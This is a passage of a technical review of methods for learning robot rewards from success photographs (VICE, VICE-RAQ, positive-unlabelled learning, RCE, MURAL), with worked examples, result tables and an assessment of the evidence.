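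Drawing negatives from the whole buffer also keeps the scores of real successes high for longer. Suppose that, after the same 5,000 steps, the policy instead learns to put the mug on the coaster in clear view, as 90% of the photographs show it. The score is 0.96 with negatives from the whole buffer, where old failures far outnumber the new successes, but would be 0.53 with negatives from only the latest 250 steps. This matters in a run of only 6,200 steps because the robot may have little time left after it first succeeds.

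The second change concerns the actions. In the off-policy version, a network f that depends only on the image estimates the logarithm of the event probability p from the previous section. But the discriminator still contains π(a | s), so evaluating it on a success photograph requires an action. The algorithm samples one from the current policy, as if the robot were in the pictured scene.

Singh and colleagues argue that using the policy's actions has the same end point as using the user's own, because by the end of training the policy will act as an expert would. This argument applies only if training converges, which it doesn't guarantee. At the start, the policy is close to random, so its actions have little to do with keeping a mug on a coaster. Still, the substitution prevents the discriminator from recognising success photographs by quirks in how a person chose the actions.

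The off-policy version also uses a simpler reward, f(s) alone, because soft actor-critic's entropy term already supplies the −log π part of the 2018 reward.

### Combining queries with the policy's own states

VICE-RAQ starts with only success examples. The robot acts and fills the replay buffer. The discriminator then trains on positives from the success set, with actions sampled from the policy, and on negatives from the buffer. Soft actor-critic updates the policy with f(s) as the reward. At fixed intervals, a person sees the state with the highest f since the last query and says whether it is a success. If the answer is yes, the image joins the success set.

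If the answer is no, the algorithm does nothing with it. The state is already in the replay buffer, and the discriminator treats everything in the buffer as a failure, so there is nothing to add. The methods differ in where their classifiers get their training data:

| Method | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naive classifier | Initial set | Initial set |
| RAQ | Initial set and "yes" answers | Initial set and "no" answers |
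| Off-policy VICE | Initial set | All states in the buffer |
| VICE-RAQ | Initial set and "yes" answers | All states in the buffer |

In RAQ, queries correct false positives, which was the main argument for asking about the highest-scoring state. In VICE-RAQ the buffer corrects them, so queries serve only to find new successes. The scarcity of successes still justifies asking about the highest-scoring state, but the risk of the policy exploiting the classifier's errors no longer does.

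A query can therefore help VICE-RAQ only once the robot has succeeded. Suppose the robot first gets the mug onto the coaster at step 3,100, halfway through the run. The 12 queries before that point can only produce "no", so the person could have skipped them without changing the outcome, and at most 13 of the 25 answers can affect the reward.

A "yes" has more influence than a single label among thousands normally would, because the discriminator sees the confirmed image mostly as a success. The image stays in the replay buffer, where it still serves as a negative, but it may be one of 5,000 images there and is one of only 81 in the success set. In a batch with equal numbers of positives and negatives, it therefore appears about 62 times as often labeled a success as labeled a negative. For that image alone, the discriminator's optimal output is 0.98. New positives also come from the robot's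 own camera during training, so they show the arm and the objects as the policy actually leaves them, which staged photographs may not.

### One query on the bookshelf task

In one of the real-robot tasks, the arm has to push a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Each attempt starts with the robot holding the book, but the arm's starting position varies. The shelf has more than one empty slot, and the 80 success photographs show the book in one of two slots. Singh shows several images that the system selected for labelling in this task. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the algorithm.

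At step 5,000, the system computes f for each of the 250 images since the last query. At the robot's average pace, these cover about two and a half minutes. Most show the book in the air or pressed against the books already on the shelf. In the highest-scoring image, the book seems to stand in the left slot. The system shows this image to the person, who sees that the book is actually in front of the shelf.

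The person answers no, so under VICE-RAQ, training continues as it would have without the question. If the policy keeps returning to this position, similar images will accumulate in the buffer and the discriminator will lower their score. RAQ would instead add the image to the labelled set as a failure and retrain the classifier immediately. The other 249 images would not affect RAQ's classifier, even if many showed the same mistake from a slightly different angle.

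At step 5,250, the highest-scoring image shows the book fully inside the right slot. The person answers yes, and the image joins the success set, which grows to 81. Over the next updates, the discriminator learns to score this image and similar ones higher. Soft actor-critic then recomputes the rewards of old attempts drawn from the buffer, so an earlier attempt that ended with the book in the same slot gets a higher reward even though nobody labelled it. The critic raises its value estimates for the movements that led there, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat them.

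### The six tasks

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on three simulated tasks and three real ones. All six used a real or simulated Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. The camera images were smaller in simulation, at 48 by 48 pixels.

In simulation, the robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or pick up a tennis ball and hold it at a set spot 20 cm above the table. The starting positions of the mug and the ball varied. The door started closed in half of the attempts and up to 15 degrees open in the others. The real robot's tasks were pushing the mug, draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and the bookshelf task. *Real World Robot Learning*, Singh's doctoral thesis (2021), plots the simulated results against the number of steps, so readers can work out how many queries each run included.

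| Task | Success examples | Steps per run | Steps between queries | Queries per run | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (simulated) | 10 | 500,000 | 25,000 | 20 | |
| Door (simulated) | 10 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 30 | |
| Ball (simulated) | 10 | 800,000 | 1,000 | 800 | |
| Mug (real) | 80 | 6,200 | 250 | 25 | 1.5 hours |
| Cloth (real) | 80 | 25,000 | 500 | 50 | 4 hours |
| Book (real) | 80 | 19,000 | 250 | 75 | 3 hours |

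The ball task used 800 queries, more than ten times as many as any other task, which is hard to reconcile with the "modest number" that the method is supposed to need. A simulator can answer 800 queries automatically, but answering them for a real robot would be a long day's work for a person. This result therefore shows what VICE-RAQ can do with plentiful labels but not with a few dozen.

For the real tasks, the person had to answer a question roughly every two and a half to five minutes. Each answer takes seconds, but someone has to be available for the whole run unless the robot can wait.

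### Results in simulation

The simulated experiments compared five rewards: VICE-RAQ, off-policy VICE, RAQ, the naive classifier and the true sparse reward. Each had five runs per task with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the network's initial weights and all other random choices in a run.

On the mug task, VICE-RAQ and VICE succeeded with all five seeds, while the other three methods succeeded with only some. On the door, VICE-RAQ reached a success rate of nearly 100% in every run. VICE and RAQ each succeeded in only some runs, and the naive classifier and the sparse reward failed with all but one seed. On the ball task, VICE-RAQ was well ahead, VICE did slightly better than RAQ, and the other two methods failed in most runs.

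Singh is slightly inconsistent about the mug task. Singh reports in the text that RAQ failed in some runs and VICE did not, but describes RAQ in the graph's caption as comparable to VICE-RAQ. On the other two tasks, VICE-RAQ clearly did better than either VICE or RAQ alone.

The sparse reward mostly failed on the door and ball tasks even though it is always correct, probably because it lacks shaping. Shaping also probably explains VICE's advantage over the true signal on Ant and Pusher. Singh and colleagues encouraged shaping by training the classifier on blends of pairs of images so that its scores change gradually.

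### Results on the real robot

The real-world experiments left out the sparse reward because nothing in the scene could measure success automatically. After training, each policy had 10 attempts at its task.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | Off-policy VICE | Naive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The naive classifier failed on every task, so 80 good photographs were not enough when the reward stayed fixed. Removing the queries from VICE-RAQ, which leaves VICE, cut the success rate from 100% to 0% on the mug and from 100% to 60% on the book. Removing the policy's own states as negatives, which leaves RAQ, cut it to 60% on the mug and 0% on the book. On the cloth, either addition alone was enough. Only VICE-RAQ learned all three tasks, but neither addition was consistently more important.

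Singh and colleagues don't explain why the mug depended more on queries and the book more on the policy's states, and the difference may be chance. In simulation, VICE without queries solved the mug task with every seed, starting from only 10 examples. On the real robot it had 80 examples and scored 0%. But the two tasks differed in training length as well as in the camera. A simulated run lasted up to 500,000 steps, about 80 times as long as the real one, so VICE might have learned to push the real mug if it had trained for more than 90 minutes.

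The bookshelf policy usually put the book in whichever slot was nearer to the arm's starting position, a behavior that a single goal photograph could not have produced. This fits the log-probability reward, which favors early success, because the nearer slot takes fewer steps to reach.

### How far can these results be trusted?

Ten attempts per policy give only rough estimates of success rates. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 69% to 100% for a policy that succeeds 10 times out of 10, from 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10, and from 0% to 31% for 0 out of 10. The gap between 100% and 0% is therefore far too large to be luck, but the gap between 100% and 60% could be. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

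A more serious problem is that the 10 attempts test only one trained policy, so they don't show how reliably the method produces successful policies. Training involves a lot of luck. With VICE and RAQ on the simulated door, some seeds succeeded and others failed under identical settings. If the same is true on the real robot, a 0% in the table could be an unlucky run of a method that often works, and more evaluation attempts would not reveal this.

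Singh and colleagues used five seeds for the simulated tasks but do not state how many training runs they did for each result on the real robot. If every method trained for as long as VICE-RAQ, one run per method and task would have taken about 34 hours of robot time, and five would have taken about 170, so each cell of the table is probably a single run. The thesis, two years later, contains the same table and adds no further runs.

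On that assumption, VICE-RAQ succeeded in all three of its training runs in the table. A method that worked only half the time would do this by luck once in eight tries. The simulated results make luck a less likely explanation, because VICE-RAQ's five seeds gave similar results by the end of training on each task. RAQ and VICE varied a lot between seeds, so the simulations don't make their individual figures more reliable in the same way. The ranking of VICE-RAQ above the others is therefore fairly credible, but the apparent finding that one task needs queries and another needs the policy's states is much weaker.

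All of the real-robot experiments also come from one laboratory, at Berkeley, and use one model of arm, the Sawyer. AVID provides some further support for asking people about promising states, but it comes from the same laboratory and uses the same model of arm. The code that Singh and colleagues released reproduces only the simulated tasks, so repeating the robot experiments would require rebuilding the set-up. No other group appears to have done this. However, other researchers can use part of the method through *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, which offers VICE as one way to train a reward classifier.

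The closest thing to an independent test of VICE-RAQ is in *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), which used it as a baseline for a new method on three families of simulated tasks: picking up an object and moving it to a target in mid-air, turning on a faucet, and opening a cabinet door. Instead of querying a person, VICE-RAQ could query the simulator's true success condition without limit. It never succeeded on any of the three.

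These tasks were considerably harder than the 2019 ones, so this isn't a failed replication. One policy had to reach and then grasp or turn many different objects, 74 of them in the first family. In two of the three real tasks from 2019, the robot already held the cloth or the book when the attempt began. Mu and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and researchers usually put less effort into tuning a baseline. Still, they gave the competing method unlimited labels, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the result.

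Their explanation is that VICE-RAQ only separates success states from everything else. Early in training, nearly every state is far from success and gets a low reward, so the robot has little to guide it. They say this agrees with observations in *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2020), where robots learned to insert pegs and USB plugs using a reward based on estimated progress through the task. The way VICE-RAQ handles answers also fits this explanation. A robot that never succeeds can only receive "no", and a "no" adds nothing to the training data, so even with unlimited answers the robot would learn no more than it would with off-policy VICE.

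## What can success examples alone not tell the learner?

VICE and VICE-RAQ treat every state in the replay buffer as a failure, so they mislabel the robot's own successes, and they mislabel more of them as the robot improves. Success examples alone also don't determine how likely a given state is to be a success, because that depends partly on how often the user saw similar states that failed. Researchers have built methods to address each problem, and yes-or-no queries help with both, though less than one might expect.

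### Successes in the replay buffer

Say that a fraction h of the states in the buffer are real successes, and that they look like the user's examples. If a share q of the examples show a particular view of the mug on the coaster, that view makes up a share hq of the buffer. With equal numbers of examples and buffer states in each batch, the ideal classifier returns

D = q / (q + hq) = 1 / (1 + h)

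A real success therefore scores 1.0 when the buffer holds no successes, 0.91 at h = 0.1, 0.67 at h = 0.5 and 0.5 at h = 1.

This decline is harmless on its own, because every success loses by the same factor and a state unlike any example still scores 0, so successes still score higher than failures. The problem is memorisation. At h = 0.5, a classifier that scores all successes alike can't get its average loss below 0.48, while one that has memorised the user's 80 photographs and scores everything else as a failure can get close to zero. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards memorisation, which leaves the robot with no reward for a real success. At h = 0 this pressure is absent, because a classifier that recognises success can reach zero loss without memorising.

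Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to tell an expert's states from the learner's and uses its output as the reward. Xu and Denil (2019) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that, as the learner's policy improved, the discriminator kept scoring its training demonstrations as successes, but its scores for other demonstrations by the same expert fell.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*. Their method labels every attempt by its outcome, then trains a discriminator to separate successful attempts from failed ones. In one simulated task, they deliberately put successful attempts among the negatives, in varying proportions. The robot learned more slowly as the proportion increased. The test covered only that task, which started from 200 demonstrations,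 but it isolates the effect of the wrong labels.

### Treating the buffer as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from known positives and a pile of cases that may be either positive or negative. Xu and Denil apply it to rewards. Let η be the assumed share of successes in the buffer. If someone had sorted the buffer into successes and failures, the natural loss would be

η · E_examples[ −log D ] + (1 − η) · E_failures[ −log(1 − D) ]

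where each E is an average over the states named beside it. Nobody has sorted the buffer, so the second average is unavailable. But the buffer is a mixture, η parts success and 1 − η parts failure. If its successes resemble the examples, then

E_buffer[ −log(1 − D) ] = η · E_examples[ −log(1 − D) ] + (1 − η) · E_failures[ −log(1 − D) ]

Solving for the failures term and substituting it gives the positive-unlabelled loss:

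loss = η · E_examples[ −log D ] + E_buffer[ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E_examples[ −log(1 − D) ]

The first term raises the scores of the success examples. The second lowers the scores of everything in the buffer, as VICE does. The third cancels the second term's effect on successes in the buffer, using the success examples in their place.

Suppose 20% of the buffer are successes, and the classifier scores successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1. The loss is 2.30 for labelling a success as a failure and 0.11 for labelling a failure correctly, so the buffer average is 0.2 × 2.30 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.54. Subtracting the successes' contribution, 0.2 × 2.30, leaves 0.08, which is the failures' contribution, calculated without identifying any individual failure.

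The ideal classifier under this loss returns η/h for a real success. If η equals h, a success scores 1 however many successes the buffer holds, which removes the bias. If η is too low, some bias remains. If η is too high, the third term outweighs the second on successful states, and the classifier can lower its loss without limit by pushing their scores towards 1. A neural network that memorises the examples can also lower its loss without limit, even when η is correct. Xu and Denil therefore use a version of the loss that Kiryo and colleagues proposed in 2017. The second and third terms together estimate the loss on failures, which can't be negative, so this version stops their sum from falling below zero, or below a small negative limit.

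### Does the correction help in practice?

Xu and Denil tested the loss on three simulated tasks: walking on two legs, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. Their positives were full expert demonstrations, 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Every method came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, the corrected version learned faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. At stacking, the corrected version fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin, and GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. GAIL was a strong baseline here because its training images were heavily distorted to discourage memorisation. Without the distortion, it failed at lifting from the start.

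These results are stronger evidence for the loss function than for using success examples. Most frames of a demonstration show the task still under way, so the classifier learned to recognise an expert at work rather than a finished task.

Xu and Denil also used the positive-unlabelled loss to keep policies from exploiting a reward model's errors. They trained reward models on annotated states from runs of varying quality. In lifting, the arm learned to drop the object once the gripper had left the camera's view, and still received high reward. In stacking, it learned to hide all the objects from the camera. Xu and Denil then used the loss to train a second classifier that estimated whether a state resembled the annotated ones, and set the reward to zero when it did not. With this check, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

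The weak point is η, the share of the robot's states that are successes, which is unknown and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil chose a fixed value by trial. In lifting, the classifier labeled everything a failure at low values of η and everything a success at high values, and 0.5 worked best. They report that at the end of training the classifier scored about the right share of the robot's states, η, as successes. This is weak evidence that η was right, because the ideal classifier under this loss gives the buffer an average score of η whatever the true share is.

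Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, worked with stored data, so the share of successes stays constant, though it is still unknown. Their method, offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), trains a reward model on demonstrations and unlabelled attempts, scores all the stored data with that model, and trains a policy on the scored data without any new robot experience.

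ORIL was tested on four simulated robot-arm tasks. Each task had 8,000 stored attempts, of which between 161 and 298 served as demonstrations. An attempt lasted 400 steps and earned a reward of 1 for each step in which the task was solved.

| Reward used for training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| Same model without it | 173 | 232 |
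| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction helped on both tasks by more than the spread between runs, though each figure averages only three runs. Giving all unlabelled states a reward of 0, as a fully memorising classifier would, was worst on both tasks. A different remedy penalises the reward model if it can tell demonstrations from other attempts in the first ten frames, before anything has happened. It scored 224 on the sliding task and only 178 on the stacking task.

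Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout and state that only about 25% of the attempts succeeded, which would mean that the method tolerates an η twice the true value. But they also say that each successful attempt had a one in sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so 161 to 298 demonstrations imply that 32% to 60% of the attempts succeeded. An η of 0.5 may therefore have been close to correct on some tasks.

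In another experiment, on simulated movement tasks, they doubled the stored data by adding only poor attempts, which roughly halved the share of good ones, but did not change η. Performance rose by 10% on one task, stayed about the same on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. So the method can still work with a wrong η, but not reliably.

### Why examples don't fix the probability of success

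Even a perfectly sorted set of examples leaves a question open. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, set it out with Bayes' rule:

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

The examples show how often each kind of state occurs among successes, p(s | success). They don't show how often the user came across that state at all, p(s), or what share of the user's states were successes, p(success).

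Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that puts objects away on shelves. Suppose 60 of the 80 photographs show an object on the upper shelf and 20 show one on the lower shelf. The user may have left only 20 objects on the lower shelf, all of which counted as successes. Or the user may have left 200 there, of which only 20 counted because the others were in the wrong box, a difference the camera angle hides. The photographs are the same in both cases, but an object on the lower shelf has a success probability of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

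A method that learns from examples therefore has to assume something about p(s). One option is to assume that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's data. In effect, this means the user and the robot have the same abilities. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, VICE and the 2019 robot system both rely on this assumption without stating it. Fu and colleagues' claim that their learned p converges to the true probability of the event also depends on it. Positive-unlabelled learning makes the same assumption, because the classifier that minimises its loss is Bayes' rule with the buffer's frequencies as p(s) and η as p(success).

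The shelf example shows what happens when the assumption is false. A person tends to put things at eye level, while a robot arm might mostly reach the lower shelf. Suppose the upper shelf makes up 1% of the robot's states and the lower shelf 9%. The ratio of p(s | success) to p(s) is then 0.75/0.01 = 75 for the upper shelf and 0.25/0.09 = 2.8 for the lower. If the reward is the natural logarithm of this ratio, the robot earns 3.3 more per step for using the upper shelf, even if the user considers both equally good and the upper shelf is much harder to reach.

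For many tasks, the problem comes from the methods, not the data. If the picture shows whether the mug is on the coaster, every state that looks like a genuine example has a success probability of 1, however often it appears among the examples. But the methods above all score states by frequency, so they rank some successes above others even though the user has no preference between them.

### Planning for the worst case

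The other option that Eysenbach and colleagues offer is to assume nothing about p(s) and prepare for the worst. The learner looks for the policy that does best when an adversary chooses p(s) to make that policy's success probability as low as possible. The adversary's best choice gives low weight to successes that the policy already reaches often and high weight to those it neglects. Once the adversary has chosen, maximising success is equivalent to maximising the overlap

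Σₛ √( p_policy(s) · p(s | success) )

where p_policy(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting less. This is the same as minimising a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the squared Hellinger distance.

In the shelf example, counting only the time after the object is on a shelf, a policy that always uses the upper shelf has an overlap of √0.75 ≈ 0.87, one that always uses the lower shelf has an overlap of 0.5, and one that uses the upper shelf three-quarters of the time reaches the maximum of 1. Favouring the upper shelf helps if the user later withdraws the lower-shelf photographs because they were mislabelled. But if both shelves are fine, maximising the overlap makes the robot copy the user's habits, which success examples were supposed to avoid.

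Eysenbach and colleagues argue that collecting new data with the current policy has a similar effect to a separate algorithm for the worst case, which they don't build. Their reason is that, as in VICE, a state's score falls as the robot visits it more often. In a two-dimensional navigation task with two groups of success states, a learner with fixed data went straight to the nearer group, while one that kept collecting data visited both. They say their theoretical support for this is weak, since it requires a policy that spends every step in a success state.

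### Learning future success directly

Their main proposal, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), trains a single classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the task will be solved in the future if the learner takes action a in state s. The policy then favours actions with high scores, so there is no separate reward. The methods above, by contrast, learn a reward first and then use reinforcement learning to find the actions that lead to it.

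"In the future" means at a random later step, where each further step of delay is slightly less likely than the one before. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the experiments, sets how quickly the chances shrink. RCE weights its training data so that the classifier's odds, C/(1 − C), estimate the probability of future success. These odds satisfy a recursion:

odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · E[ odds(s′, a′) ]

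Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. The recursion has the form of an ordinary value function in reinforcement learning, with the success probability in place of the reward. RCE doesn't need to know that probability, because it trains on the examples instead:

loss = (1 − γ) · E_examples[ −log C(s, a) ] + E_buffer[ −γw log C(s, a) − log(1 − C(s, a)) ]

w = E[ C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)) ]

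The first term trains the classifier to recognise the examples, with actions from the current policy, as in off-policy VICE. The middle term labels every state in the buffer as a positive, with a weight w that depends on how promising the next state is. This weight is *bootstrapped*, meaning it comes from the classifier's current prediction. The last term labels the same states as negatives.

For example, if the classifier returns 1/3 for the next state, its odds there are 0.5 and w = 0.5. A buffer state that always leads there and isn't itself a success then has an ideal score of 0.331, which corresponds to odds of 0.495. One step earlier the odds are 0.490, and 50 steps before the promising state they are 0.30. The prediction thus spreads backwards from the examples, with the odds falling by 1% per step, so states on the way to success no longer count as plain failures.

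The loss above leaves out a factor of p(success) that multiplies the first term in the full derivation. In the ideal case, leaving it out scales all the odds equally and doesn't change which action is best, so RCE needs no estimate like η. But the odds then don't give true probabilities, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated. RCE also still assumes that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's data.

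### How RCE compared with learned rewards

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks, each with 200 success examples. In five of them, a Sawyer arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, put the lid on a box or move an object into a bin. The other two were opening a door and hammering a nail. The learner received positions rather than images. The baselines were VICE, the rewards from ORIL and Xu and Denil's method with η = 0.5, and two imitation methods, DAC and SQIL. DAC is an off-policy method related to GAIL, and SQIL gives the examples a reward of 1 and everything else 0.

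RCE did best on all seven tasks. None of the baselines made progress on bin picking or hammering. SQIL, the strongest baseline, made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE and reached lower final performance.

RCE often needed far fewer than 200 examples. It did about as well with 20 on the puck task and with one on the drawer task, but it needed 100 on a simple reaching task.

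RCE's advantage was smaller when the methods learned from images. All the methods made some progress at reaching for an object whose position or size varied, though RCE learned faster. Only RCE made progress at clearing an object off the table. No method could learn image versions of the seven main tasks. The 2019 real-robot experiments all used images, so these results do not establish that RCE could replace VICE-RAQ on those tasks.

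The comparison also favours RCE in two ways. ORIL and Xu and Denil's method were designed for full demonstrations but received only end states here. When Eysenbach and colleagues instead gave RCE states from full demonstrations, it failed. RCE also trains on predictions from ten steps ahead as well as one, which alone substantially improved its results on the puck and drawer tasks. The SQIL baseline lacked this feature, so RCE's advantage over SQIL can't be attributed entirely to its recursive loss. Still, total failure on bin picking and hammering is hard to explain by tuning.

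### What do yes-or-no answers add?

In VICE-RAQ, a "yes" outweighs the wrong label on one success and also helps with similar images. But if the robot spends 1,000 of the mug run's 6,200 steps in success, and at most 13 queries come after its first success, at least 987 successes are still labelled only as failures in training. RAQ without VICE avoids this problem because a person labels all its negatives.

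Answers could help more if they were used to estimate η. If the system asked about 25 random states from the buffer and the person said yes to five, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 41%. This is a rough estimate, but better than a guess of 0.5. RAQ's answers can't be used this way directly, because its queries favour high-scoring states, so the share of "yes" answers will usually be higher than the share of successes.

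VICE-RAQ also discards every "no". Xu and Denil give a formula that adds known failures to the positive-unlabelled loss, but they didn't test it. The formula assumes that those failures are typical, whereas RAQ looks for the ones that most resemble successes. Discarding them may do little harm if η is known. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyses a learner whose queries return either "yes" or nothing. If the true share of positives is known, the learner can rule out any classifier that labels more than that share as positive. False positives then can't much exceed false negatives, so finding missed positives limits both kinds of error. If the share is unknown, the learner has to narrow it down as it goes.

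In the shelf example, a "yes" for the lower shelf supplies what the success examples lack, which is information about p(success | s) that doesn't depend on how often the user puts things there. RAQ uses the answer as a label for that state. VICE-RAQ adds the state to the success set, which turns the answer back into a frequency. The lower shelf's share of the set rises from 20 in 80 to 21 in 81, and the upper shelf's advantage falls only from 3.30 to 3.25. If the picture hides whether the object is in the right box, the person can't answer reliably either, so a query doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

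Labelling every attempt gives the learner more information than success examples alone. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a recursion much like RCE's but replaces the examples with a yes-or-no label at the end of each attempt. The model learns to match that label at the last step and its own prediction for the next step at every earlier one. Successes and failures both come from the robot's own attempts, so the method needs neither η nor an assumption about what the user visited. In the ideal case, it recovers the probability that the current policy will succeed, given the observations so far. On a set of simulated tasks, training with this reward raised success rates by 5.4% to 13.8% over the starting policy.

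Outcome labels require a judgement on every attempt, which isn't always worth the effort. On several sets of simulated tasks, Tsao and colleagues' method, which keeps adding new successes to its positives, beat a version of GAIL whose positives stayed fixed. But when the robot started from a 0% success rate with 200 demonstrations, GAIL did equally well without any outcome labels. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two methods were training on nearly the same positives and negatives in that case, which is expected while h is close to zero.

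## What guides the learner before its first success?

VICE treats everything in the replay buffer as a failure, which is usually correct early in training. But if the classifier separates the user's photographs from the buffer perfectly, every state the robot can currently reach scores close to zero, and a failure that comes close to success earns no more than any other. The robot then has no more guidance than a sparse reward would give it.

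Li and colleagues use the zigzag maze described earlier to show that a classifier trained until it fits the data can place a sharp boundary anywhere between the success examples and the learner's own states, with scores near zero on the learner's side. They compare this to a known problem in generative adversarial networks, where a perfect discriminator provides no signal for improving the generator.

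Taking the logarithm of the score is of limited help. Suppose the classifier returns 0.01 for one failing state and 0.0001 for another. The log rewards are −4.61 and −9.21, but the classifier's loss on these two states is only 0.01 and 0.0001, so training does little to make the classifier score the more promising state higher. The gap of 4.6 in reward may therefore be arbitrary rather than a measure of progress.

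Penalising large weights (*weight decay*) or ending training early keeps the classifier from fitting so sharply, but this smoothing helps only if states that look alike are also only a few steps apart. In the maze, this kind of smoothing left the learner stuck behind the final wall.

### Mixup

Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier in 2019 with *mixup*, which trains it on blends of two images. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the images and yᵢ and yⱼ their labels, the blended example is

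s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The algorithm draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, the value tested, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Larger values of α favour blends closer to half and half.

Blending an image of the mug on the coaster (label 1) with an image of the mug 20 cm away (label 0) gives a training example between the two. If the first image has weight λ = 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 100 in the second gets brightness 170, and the label becomes 0.7. The cross-entropy loss on this blend is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier returns 0.7. If it returned 0.99, the loss would be 1.39. The classifier therefore can't minimise its loss by returning scores near 0 or 1 everywhere, and its scores have to change gradually between the two images.

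However, the blended image shows two faint mugs, not one mug partway to the coaster. Mixup makes the score change gradually as the pixels change, which guides the robot only if those changes happen to match progress on the task.

In simulation, mixup greatly helped with opening the door and picking up the ball but slightly hurt performance at pushing the mug. Singh and colleagues give no figures for this comparison and don't explain the difference. The mug task may have needed less guidance, since the learner sometimes solved it even with the sparse reward. The researchers suggest that smoothed classifiers made learning on the real robot more efficient, but they report no real-robot runs without the smoothing.

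### How MURAL scores an unfamiliar state

A classifier has no good grounds for scoring a state near zero if the robot has never been there. MURAL, the method of Li and colleagues, corrects this overconfidence with *conditional normalised maximum likelihood* (CNML), which measures how well each label could fit a state. To score a state s:

1. Add s to the training data as a success, train the classifier until it fits the enlarged data as well as it can, and record the probability p₁ that it gives to success at s.
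2. Go back to the original data, add s as a failure, train again, and record the probability p₀ that the classifier gives to failure at s.
3. Set the reward to r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s is unlike anything in the data, either label is easy to fit, so p₁ and p₀ are both near 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If s resembles many known failures, labelling it a success conflicts with those examples, so p₁ and the reward are low.

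The simplest case is a classifier that keeps a separate probability for every state, so that nothing it learns about one state affects another. Suppose s appears in the data g times as a success and n times as a failure. The best-fitting probability of success is just the share of successes. Adding one success makes it p₁ = (g + 1)/(n + g + 1), and adding one failure instead gives p₀ = (n + 1)/(n + g + 1). The reward is then

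r(s) = (g + 1) / (n + g + 2)

For a state that never appears among the success examples, g = 0 and the reward after n visits is 1/(n + 2). A new state gets 0.5. After eight visits, p₁ is 1/9 and p₀ is 1, so the reward is 0.1, and after 98 visits it is 0.01. An ordinary classifier of the same kind would give the state zero reward after one visit.

This is a form of *count-based exploration*, which gives the learner a bonus for reaching a state and reduces the bonus with each return. Keeping explicit counts is difficult when the state is a set of continuous measurements, because the learner almost never returns to exactly the same state. CNML does not need explicit counts because a neural network can treat similar states as near repeats.

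The n in the formula refers to the classifier's data, which is only a sample. In MURAL, the sample holds 2,048 states, half of them from the buffer. Once the buffer contains 100,000 states, eight visits to one state add an average of 0.08 entries to the sample. Late in training, the reward therefore depends more on the state's share of the robot's experience than on the number of visits.

A reward based only on visit counts would send the robot everywhere, including places unrelated to the task. A neural network adds some direction, because a new state that resembles the success examples is easier for it to label a success than a failure, so the state scores above 0.5. In the ball-picking task, MURAL's rewards rose smoothly towards the target height and could guide the arm before it had ever lifted the ball that high. In the maze, the learner had visited only about 70% of the states when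 it settled on a solution.

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the maze in which this direction could not help. They divided the maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar descriptions. Unlike VICE, MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, though it did better in the original maze. So the novelty bonus and the resemblance to success both seem to matter in the reward.

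### Making the calculation affordable

CNML needs two complete rounds of classifier training for every state it scores. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, or between four and six hours for every 1,000 steps of robot experience. They reduced this time with *meta-learning*, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new training problems.

Each practice problem consists of the existing data plus one extra state with a chosen label. Meta-learning adjusts the classifier's starting weights so that a single update fits such a problem well. To score a new state, MURAL makes one update from those weights with the success label and another with the failure label, then compares the two results as before. This takes about 0.009 seconds per state. A full round of 1,000 steps takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier.

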